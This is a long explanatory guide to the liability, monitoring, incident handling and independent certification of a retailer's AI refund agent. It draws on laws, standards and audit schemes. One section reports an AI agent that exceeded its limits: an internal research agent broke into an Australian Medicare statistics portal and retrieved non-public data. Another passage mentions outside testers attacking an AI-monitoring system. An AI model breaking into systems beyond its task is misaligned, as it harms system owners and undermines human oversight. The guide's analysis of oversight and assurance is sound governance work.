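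The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording would cover the model provider, the integrator and the retailer.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban in AB 316 "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The customer would still have to prove her case under existing law, which already makes people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care. AB 316 stops the provider, integrator and retailer from assigning a share of the cost to the agent, but does not decide how they would split it among themselves.

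The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so a retailer that builds an agent on someone else's model and runs it under its own brand is probably both a provider and a deployer.

The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, generally keep the logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The last requirement addresses Elish's problem fairly directly, because it concerns what the reviewer can do.

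An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. A refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk on either ground, although a system that decides which customers can buy on credit probably would be. The Act still requires providers to design systems like the refund agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI. But regulators enforce the Act, mainly through fines, and it does not determine whether the customer gets her $120.

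The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out when injured people can claim compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The maker of a faulty component can be liable too, and no company can use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

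The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It would help someone if a defective AI agent deleted their family photographs. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the customer with the jacket would have to rely on national contract or consumer law.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for harms with many contributors. It moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to the companies best placed to prevent the harm. It also gives those companies a reason to be careful even when nobody can identify the person at fault. However, it can compensate victims without producing an explanation of what went wrong.

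### What bank regulators expect

Banks have worked on this question for longer than most companies, because they rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. British and American regulators now take different approaches to it.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Document | SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Joint guidance from three regulators, April 2026 |
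| Main audience | Firms with approval to calculate capital requirements with their own models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Who answers | A senior manager | Clear roles, which each bank sets |
| Suppliers' models | Included | Included |
| Generative AI and agents | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. According to the regulator's *Overview of the principles*, the bank's board appoints an accountable individual to put the whole framework into practice. That person has to be able to show that the bank tests and controls its models, but doesn't answer for every wrong output. Under separate rules for senior managers, the regulator can penalise someone who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

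The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the American regulator of national banks, announces guidance that replaces rules from 2011. The guidance leaves out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it.

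American banks are still responsible for their AI agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools remain subject to general expectations for risk management and governance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. But a bank that wants to put an agent in charge of disputed card payments has less guidance on who should answer for it than it would for an ordinary credit-scoring model. The bank could reasonably follow the British approach and name a senior manager anyway.

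### Contracts and insurance

The retailer may legally have to pay the customer, but how much it can recover from its suppliers depends on its contracts with them. Software companies commonly supply their products "as is", exclude indirect losses and limit their liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the retailer pays the integrator $3,000 a month under such terms. If the missing return limits had misled 500 customers about items costing $120 each, refunds would come to $60,000, but the retailer could recover at most $36,000, and only if it proved that the integrator had broken the contract.

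Before signing, the retailer could ask its suppliers for:

- notice before any change to the model, and a version number in every record
- access to the logs and help with investigating a failure
- a deadline for correcting serious faults
- a liability limit based on the likely loss instead of the fee

A small retailer has little chance of changing a large model provider's standard terms. It may have more success negotiating with the integrator, and it can protect itself from the provider's changes by testing each new version before using it. The clothing brand also has some bargaining power, and could require the retailer to honour anything the agent tells a customer about the brand's goods, so that customers wouldn't have to argue over the small print.

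Insurance is a less certain source of money. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. However, there were few generative AI products to sue over in 2021, and Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, has a commercial interest in the subject.

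Some gaps in cover come from exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Other gaps come from the type of policy. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and damage to property, so it probably wouldn't pay for a false statement about returns even without an exclusion. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from faulty services, is a closer match. The retailer should describe specific failures to its insurer, such as the jacket and a leaked address, and ask it to confirm in writing which ones the policy covers. It should also check the excess, the part of each claim that it pays itself. With an excess of $10,000, the insurer would pay nothing towards a single $120 refund.

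### Whether a named owner helps

The case for naming one person rests on the problem of many hands. If five parties each contributed to a failure, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it, and nobody fills in the empty field. A product owner responsible for that field has a reason to ask the integrator about it. The customer-service manager can also call the owner, who can notice when three complaints in different departments have the same cause.

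The argument against naming an owner is that the company may mainly want someone to blame when something goes wrong. An owner who expects punishment has a motive to define "wrongful refund" narrowly or to discourage staff from reporting failures. The company can also dismiss the owner, announce that it has dealt with the problem and leave the system unchanged. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a clear duty to watch the road, but she had not designed the car or chosen to test it with only one person on board.

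There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Kim and colleagues found gaps in knowledge and consultation, but did not test whether naming owners reduces failures. A 2020 review of Britain's rules for senior managers found that most surveyed firms thought the rules had improved behaviour, but the firms were judging themselves.

A named owner probably improves conduct when that person controls the decision and the company still bears the cost. The duty manager in the retailer's chart can suspend the refund tool and sees refund totals every hour, so it is fair to expect an explanation from them if payments run out of control all night. That would be unfair if suspending the tool required a director's signature. Keeping the cost with the company gives its directors a reason to provide the staff and information the owner asks for.

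The clothing brand can check this without relying on the chart by asking when someone last delayed a release or suspended the refund tool, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody has ever done either, it could run a drill in which the duty manager has to stop the tool at two in the morning without calling anyone.

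## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

The retailer tested release 12 before April, with the instructions, product catalogue and customers it had at the time. Since then, the provider may have updated the model, perhaps without telling anyone. Staff may have reworded the instructions or loaded another brand's products, a sale may have brought in customers with different questions, and a manager may have raised the refund limit. Each change makes the test a poorer guide to what the agent does now. Drift means a change in a system's behaviour or performance over time, whether or not anyone altered the system on purpose.

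### What to test again

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to reassess the risks before a change takes effect, including a change made by a supplier. The amount of testing needed depends on the change. In this table, "full test" means the retailer's 4,300 random scenarios and 400 difficult cases.

| Change | Re-testing |
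|---|---|
| A reworded instruction about tone | The 400 difficult cases with the old and new wording, then the full test if any result gets worse |
| Another brand's catalogue | A software check for missing fields, and questions about a sample of the new items |
| A new returns policy | A new answer key, cases on both sides of each changed rule, then the full test |
| A new model version | The full test, with some scenarios that developers have never seen |
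| Customers who write in Spanish | A new random sample of their requests, because the English results say little about them |
| A refund limit of $2,000 | About 30,000 clean trials, because the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000, plus new attempts at fraud |
| A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | A new search for failure modes, attacks on the tool, then the full test with the tool switched on |

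The full test takes much less work the second time, because the scenarios already exist and staff read only the conversations that the automated judge flags. Last time it flagged 86, which meant about four hours of reading. Small changes can add up, so the retailer should also run the full test every quarter, even if no single change required it.

The retailer could check for unannounced model updates by running the same 200 scenarios every night with saved order records. Two hundred scenarios are too few to reveal a small rise in failures, but a sudden change in the length of replies or the share of refusals would suggest a different model. If the nightly results stay steady while failures rise in real conversations, the cause is more likely to be a change in the customers or the live data.

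### Continuous auditing

ETSI, a European standards body, published a method for repeating such checks automatically. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, replaces an occasional audit with a cycle of measurement. Applied to the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. **Collect the requirements.** The retailer gathers the laws, standards, contracts and internal policies that apply to the agent into one document. Where they conflict, the law takes priority.
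2. **Turn them into metrics.** For each requirement, the retailer identifies the risk, chooses something to measure and sets a threshold. "Customers get correct information" might become "confirmed false statements of policy, as a share of conversations, below 0.1%". It writes all this in a file that software can read, and the people who will rely on the results approve it.
3. **Set the triggers.** Some are planned, such as a weekly check or a new release. Others respond to events, such as a sudden change in what customers ask.
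4. **Collect the evidence.** Software gathers logs, settings, samples of replies and records of changes.
5. **Compare it with the thresholds.** The software records a pass or a failure for each requirement.
6. **Update the status.** The system becomes compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and the report links each result to its evidence.
7. **Check the repair.** After a failure, the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

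In one of ETSI's two invented examples, an assistant for support staff must not expose personal data in more than 0.5% of its replies and log entries. Software checks this every week and after each new release, and the sample report shows a rate of 0.3% and a pass. But the report excerpt does not give the number of items checked. If the software had found three leaks in 1,000 items, the upper 95% confidence bound on the leak rate would be nearly 0.8%, above the threshold. ETSI's rules require companies to identify known sources of uncertainty, so a buyer can reasonably ask for the sample size.

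The other example concerns software that forecasts a shop's sales. It uses the population stability index, which compares the mix of inputs now with the mix in the original data:

index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

In ETSI's example, an index above 0.20 counts as a failure. The index rises to 0.27 and stays above the threshold for three days, so the system becomes temporarily non-compliant and its owners have eight days to retrain it.

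The retailer could use the same index. When glassware raised the share of conversations about damaged goods from 5% to 20%, the index would have been 0.15 × ln(4) + (−0.15) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.23. That would have triggered an alarm before anyone had counted any failures. However, the index measures the mix of requests, not the quality of the answers. When the integrator left the return limits out of the catalogue, customers kept asking the same questions, so the index would have stayed near zero.

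The method can therefore keep evidence current, but the value of that evidence depends on the metrics. A company that chooses an easy metric will keep passing. The clothing brand should ask to approve the file in step 2, as the method allows. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* notes that the record also names the owners of each risk, so the brand could see who had accepted a threshold.

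### What finance guidance adds

Accountants have a similar problem when a company uses AI to prepare its accounts. Emett's group wrote its guidance for COSO, whose internal control framework many companies use. COSO's five sponsors include the AICPA and FEI, the association of finance executives (COSO, 2026). FEI released its own framework in June, four months after COSO's guidance.

FEI's four ways of checking outputs (human review, tests against known answers, comparison with a second model, and trend analysis) all appear in the COSO guidance, which adds validation by an outside party. FEI covers only financial reporting and concentrates on results, on the grounds that companies cannot audit the inside of a "black box". The COSO guidance also covers operations and legal compliance, and focuses more on changes. It treats instructions, data connections and thresholds as settings that need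 approval, a version history and a plan for undoing changes.

The retailer needs to check results, which can show that the agent has got worse, and to keep records of changes, which help to explain why. In one of the COSO guidance's cases, an AI process used past invoices to record a company's expected expenses. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. Nobody had changed the software, so there would have been nothing in a change log, but staff found the gap when they compared the month's figures with what they expected.

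In another case, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. Quarterly monitoring showed that a supplier's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. By then, the update could have been affecting results for most of the quarter.

IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting website, suggests signals that are easier to collect: the number of transactions, their size, and how often people override the system. The retailer already has all three. A contributor to FEI's framework says companies can automate more as their systems prove reliable over time, but that record should restart with each new model version.

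Neither document specifies how many conversations the retailer should review. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the COSO guidance is not a formal control framework or a complete list of risks and controls.

### How much a weekly review can detect

The agent handles about 2,300 conversations a week. Suppose staff review 200 of them at random, and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The chance that a weekly review finds at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200, where *p* is the failure rate, so it rises from 18% to 63%. More than a third of weekly reviews would still find no failures, even though the agent was failing five times as often.

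A single failure is also an unreliable sign that the failure rate has risen, because even at the original rate staff would find at least one in about nine weeks of the year. If the retailer waits for two failures in the same week, false alarms fall to about one a year, but the chance of noticing the rise in a given week drops to 26%. The table shows what reviewing more conversations would achieve, assuming each takes three minutes.

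| Weekly review | Staff time | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 10 hours | 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 200 at random | 10 hours | 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 500 at random | 25 hours | 3 | 1% | 46% |
| 1,000 at random | 50 hours | 4 | 2% | 74% |
| All 2,300 | 115 hours | 7 | 1% | 94% |
| Only those that the automated judge flags | Under 3 hours | 6 | 1% | 90% |

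The last row assumes that the judge still catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. It would flag about 48 conversations a week at the lower failure rate and 55 at the higher one, which is hardly a noticeable difference. But after reading the flagged conversations, staff would confirm an average of about two failures a week at the lower rate and nine at the higher one. This count is biased because it leaves out any kind of failure the judge can't recognise.

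Targeted review instead uses simple rules to select conversations, such as those about sale items or refunds just below $200. Suppose the rules select 10% of conversations and these contain 60% of the failures. At the higher failure rate of 0.5%, 200 selected conversations would contain six failures on average, compared with one in 200 chosen at random. However, the failure rate among the selected conversations would be 3%, six times the true rate, and reviewers would miss any new kind of failure that occurred only in the other 90%. As with the test cases before release, targeted review can find failures, but reviewers need a random sample to estimate how common they are.

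Complaints can come from any conversation and cost little to collect, but customers complain only about what they notice. Someone who wrongly receives $150 has no reason to write in. In the jacket example, only one of the 61 misinformed customers complained. People who find it hard to write in English may complain less often. Complaints can also fall because the complaint form has become harder to find.

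### When to limit or stop the agent

The retailer should decide in advance which signals require action, because people under pressure can usually find a reason to wait another day. It might set these rules:

| Signal | Response | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Stop the whole agent at once | Software blocks access to other customers' records, and testers can't get round it |
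| 60 refunds in a day, when 33 is usual | Suspend the refund tool but let the agent answer questions | Staff have checked the refunds and can explain the increase |
| Six confirmed failures in a week | Require approval for refunds above $50 and review more conversations | Staff have corrected the cause and the count has fallen |
| A new release brings a new kind of failure | Roll back to the previous release | The corrected release passes the full test |
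| The provider changes the model without notice | Require approval for every refund | The new version passes the full test |
| The logs stop | Suspend the refund tool | Complete records are arriving again |

A forecasting example in the COSO guidance calls for retraining or a rollback after two bad periods in a row. Waiting for a second bad period reduces false alarms and suits slow, reversible harm, but it would be a bad way to respond to leaked addresses.

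A rollback works only if the retailer has kept the old release and the provider still offers the old model. The old release may also contain an out-of-date returns policy. If the retailer stops the agent completely, it needs people to handle the conversations. At six minutes each, 2,300 conversations a week take 230 hours, which is the work of about six full-time employees. A retailer that has dismissed its support staff may be unable to follow its own rule for stopping the agent.

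### Handling an incident

The missing return limits would be a fairly ordinary incident. After the customer with the jacket complains, the retailer could handle it in this order:

1. **Preserve the records.** Staff save the conversation, the exact release and the catalogue with its empty field. If the integrator corrects the catalogue first, nobody can repeat the lookup that failed.
2. **Contain the harm.** The agent starts passing questions about this brand's return limits to a person. When money or personal data is leaking by the minute, this step comes first.
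3. **Find the cause.** Staff repeat the conversation with the field filled in. If the agent then answers correctly, the missing data was a cause, and so was the lack of a rule for empty fields. Emett and colleagues' list of causes to check also includes wrong settings, badly worded instructions and changes by suppliers.
4. **Notify.** The retailer writes to the other 60 customers, starting with those who still have time to send their items back, and tells the clothing brand and the integrator.
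5. **Revise the assurance case.** The 61 false statements put the failure rate above the threshold, so the retailer withdraws its claim for April to June. It adds missing catalogue data to the list of defeaters and tests the agent with empty fields before making a new claim.

The COSO guidance recommends keeping a log of each problem, its cause, the correction and the results of testing afterwards. The clothing brand could use this log to see whether the same cause keeps recurring.

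### Reporting duties in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written plan for monitoring it after release, and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. ETSI designed its method partly to help with Article 72, but the Act does not require companies to use it.

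Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are failures that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach.

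The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

These articles will matter for most high-risk systems only when the Act's postponed duties take effect. They probably won't cover the refund agent, although a leaked address might have to be reported under data-protection law. The clothing brand could set its own reporting deadline in the contract, such as three working days after the retailer discovers a failure that affects the brand's customers.

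### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how long a warning can take to reach the right people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

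Neither side noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI found it during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack in July, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its staff learned of it.

The email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

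Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September and criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the break-in. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, and the government released the emails and messages on 23 November. It has also set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

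An early, incomplete warning would have been more useful than a polished one in September, even though OpenAI had been searching billions of agent runs and had good reason to check its finding before alarming a government. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but only the government could repair the server, and somebody else could have used the weakness in it during those 29 days. If the AI Act's 15-day limit had applied, it would have expired on 27 August at the latest.

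The government's nine-day delay was a separate failure, which the retailer can easily avoid. The retailer and its suppliers should each name a contact for urgent reports, with a deputy, and send a test message twice a year to see how long a reply takes.

### Privacy and cost

Monitoring means that people or software read what customers wrote. If staff review a random 200 of the 2,300 conversations each week, they see about 9% of them. With the automated judge, staff read only about 50, but the judge processes all 2,300, and another company may run it. The retailer can remove names and addresses first, restrict who sees the rest and delete the text once staff have finished with it. It can't remove everything, because a reviewer checking for leaked addresses has to know whose address it was, although software can make that comparison without showing the address to anyone.

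The records are themselves a risk because they may contain personal data. In ETSI's support example, software searches both the logs and the replies for personal data and keeps the results for 180 days. The retailer could keep scores and version numbers longer than the conversations.

Some monitoring costs more than the losses it prevents. At $30 an hour, reviewing 1,000 conversations a week costs about $6,500 a month, more than three times the $2,000 monthly loss the retailer will accept. The automated judge looks like much better value. If the failure rate rises to 0.5%, the nine or so extra failures a week could cost up to $1,840 in wrongful refunds. With 200 random reviews and an alarm at two failures, the retailer would take nearly four weeks on average to notice, and could lose about $7,000. With the judge, it would usually notice in the first week or two. Staff time would cost less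 than $100 a week, on top of the cost of running the judge.

The retailer still needs a small random sample to find the failures that the judge misses. Reviewing fifty conversations a week takes two and a half hours and covers 650 in a quarter. The missing return limits affected 0.2% of conversations, so a sample of that size would have about a 73% chance of including at least one affected conversation. Even then, the reviewer would recognise the mistake only by checking the brand's own returns terms, because the return-limit field in the retailer's catalogue was empty.

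## Choosing and reading an independent assessment

So far, the retailer has produced all the evidence about its refund agent. It wrote the scenarios, chose the automated judge and counted the failures. The clothing brand may want someone else to check this work, and the retailer may want one document it can show every brand.

The retailer could apply for certification, in which an accredited or authorised body decides whether an organisation or product meets a standard. It could commission an attestation, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an independent practitioner assesses a claim against stated criteria and gives a conclusion. Or it could pay a firm to run tests and report the results. A buyer needs to find out whether the assessor tested the agent's behaviour or only checked that the retailer has a procedure for testing it.

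### Certificates for an organisation

To earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, the retailer would write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, monitor performance and correct problems. It would also record which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it applies and why. The certifier reads these documents, interviews staff and checks records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

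The certifier doesn't test the agent. In the jacket incident, the agent made 61 false statements in a quarter, twice the rate the retailer allowed. The retailer could still keep its certificate if it recorded the failures and acted on them. That is sensible for a standard about management, but the brand can't tell from the certificate how often the agent is wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten standards, laws and other tools for governing AI. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for impact.

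ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against it, so a buyer should look for an accreditation mark on the certificate. Accreditation makes it more likely that the auditor was competent, but the auditor still examined only the management system.

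The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has an AI Controls Matrix with 243 control objectives. Its STAR for AI programme lists companies' entries in a public registry. At level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and no outside auditor examines them. Level 2 builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Either level can save a buyer from sending its own questionnaire, but neither requires anyone to count how many refunds an AI system gives wrongly.

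### Assessments of a product

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the brand needs because it covers a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects the audit evidence, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised to do this. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, explains that the auditors examine the live system's code, settings and logs. AIUC tests the system's behaviour in thousands of adversarial scenarios and repeats its testing every quarter between annual audits.

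But adversarial scenarios, like the retailer's 400 difficult cases, can't show how often an honest customer gets a wrong answer. Public announcements also tend to leave out the results. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, mentioned the thousands of scenarios in its certificate announcement but not how many its agents had failed.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The company that wants the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the assessment covers. The retailer could therefore submit the part of its system that answers questions and leave out the refund tool.

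According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification in October 2026 that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. Bramwell reports the partners' claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The two parts complement each other, but a SOC 2 report may cover a whole company for a year while the tests of the agent may cover a single release, so the buyer has to check that the two scopes match. The review is also hard to call comprehensive if nobody has measured how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes.

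The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three more schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them:

- **Performance of language-model applications.** BSI tests the finished application, including the company's own data, instructions and safeguards. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abuse.
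- **Risk management for a product.** BSI assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. A successful company receives a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust.
- **High-risk biometric systems.** BSI follows the assessment procedure in the EU's AI Act. This is a pilot that helps companies to prepare, because BSI does not yet have the official status it needs to issue the formal certificate.

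The first scheme would suit the part of the refund agent that answers questions, but its listed measures concern text, so the retailer would also have to ask BSI to check refunds against order records. In the second, BSI mainly examines how the company manages risk. Only the second comes with the Mark of Trust, and a customer who saw the mark on the retailer's site could easily assume that BSI had measured the agent's accuracy.

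### Asking an accountant to repeat the work

The retailer and the brand can also design their own assessment. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out specific steps and reports the findings, without giving an opinion. For the retailer's test of release 12, the steps might be:

1. Check that all 4,300 conversation logs carry the version number of release 12.
2. Repeat the random selection from last quarter's conversations and confirm that it gives the same scenarios.
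3. Score the 86 conversations that the automated judge flagged and a random 300 that it passed, without seeing the retailer's scores.
4. Recalculate the upper bound on the failure rate.

At three minutes each, the 386 conversations would take about 19 hours to read. The accountant might report disagreeing with the retailer's score in two of them and describe both. Such a report would be more useful to the brand than a general certificate because it concerns the retailer's actual claim.

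The disadvantage is that the accountant doesn't judge whether the steps were enough. If the retailer and brand forget to include the returns terms for the brand's own clothes, nobody else is required to catch the omission. The international standard for this work also doesn't always require the accountant to be independent, so the brand should make independence a condition.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Who does the work | Does anyone test behaviour? | How long the result lasts |
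|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's documents, staff and records | A certifier, preferably an accredited one | No | Three years, with yearly audits |
| STAR for AI, level 1 | The company's answers about its own controls | The company | No | Until the company's answers go out of date |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent, with its code, settings and logs | AIUC and an auditor | Yes, mostly with attacks | A year, with quarterly tests |
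| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | BSI | Yes | As long as the application and its use stay the same |
| BSI risk management assessment | The risk management of one product | BSI | Not as its main purpose | The period on the certificate |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Whatever the parties specify | An accountant | Only if they specify it | The release and period that the procedures cover |

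### Reading a certificate for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer sends the clothing brand this invented certificate:

> The retailer's customer support agent, release 11, conforms to the Reliable Agent Standard. The assessment covers enquiries in English about orders and returns. It excludes payment functions and goods from other brands. Testing included 2,400 adversarial scenarios and ended on 20 November 2026. All critical findings have been resolved. The assessment is valid from 15 January 2027 to 14 January 2028.

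The brand can read it in five steps.

1. **Match the system and version.** The certificate covers release 11, but the retailer's claim covers release 12.
2. **Read the exclusions.** "Payment functions" leaves out the refund tool, and "goods from other brands" leaves out the brand's clothes. Little of what the brand wanted to know remains.
3. **Find the sample sizes and the failed tests.** The brand asks for the full report and learns that the assessor wrote 120 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times. If the rewordings behave alike, the 2,400 could be worth as few as 120 independent trials. The agent failed 36 of the 2,400. "Resolved" means that the retailer changed its instructions and the assessor ran the same 36 again. The agent passed them all, but nobody tried new attacks of the same kind or checked whether the changes had broken anything else.
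4. **Check the dates.** The certificate expires almost 14 months after the last test. The brand should ask what has changed since November and whether the assessor has tested the agent again.
5. **Ask who paid and who could edit.** The retailer paid the assessor, which is normal. It also read a draft and could remove anything it considered confidential. The brand should ask what it removed and whether the assessor objected.

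The certificate is accurate and its scope is stated, but it supports almost none of the retailer's main claim. It would be a reasonable basis for requesting details of the 36 failures, since some of them might also occur in release 12.

For step 3, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a useful list of what assessments of the most capable models should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, how testers tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. A buyer can ask for the same details about a support agent.

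### What payment does to an assessor

A company that pays for an assessment can choose the assessor and hire a different one next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually strong evidence on whether this affects what assessors report. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

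In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than an agent's behaviour. But a group of brands could copy this by pooling a fee, choosing the assessor themselves and having a second firm re-score a sample.

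SOC 2 shows how an assessment's credibility can suffer when buyers want a document and sellers want it cheaply. In 2026, the AICPA warned about templated SOC 2 reports, which rely on stock text instead of describing the particular company. *What to Make of AIUC-1* says that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility, and that the same pressure could affect AIUC-1 because companies choose their own auditor for it too.

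A buyer can check the report for signs of a template. The system description should include details specific to the company, such as the refund tool and its $200 limit. The test descriptions should list sample sizes and what the accountant examined. The buyer can also ask for the accounting firm's latest peer review, in which another firm checks the quality of its work.

AIUC's interest is more complicated because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses.

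That is a reason to test carefully, but only for harms that lead to insurance claims. An agent that refuses valid refunds may cost the insurer nothing. AIUC supervises new auditors, and watched Sensiba assess the customer-service company Cresta before giving Sensiba full accreditation, but a supervisor with no stake in the number of certificates would be more reassuring.

### How much outside evaluators can see

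For evidence about the model itself, the retailer depends on the provider and on any outsiders whom the provider lets in.

These outsiders do different kinds of work. OpenAI describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk, and separate sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks in their field. Only the specialists test the model's behaviour. Outsiders can also test safeguards. In October 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

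In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing standards, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access to information the company doesn't publish. A level doesn't show whether the company did well, but a favourable result at level 1 leaves far more room for hidden problems than the same result at level 4.

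Anthropic has its own three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may challenge in public |
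| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

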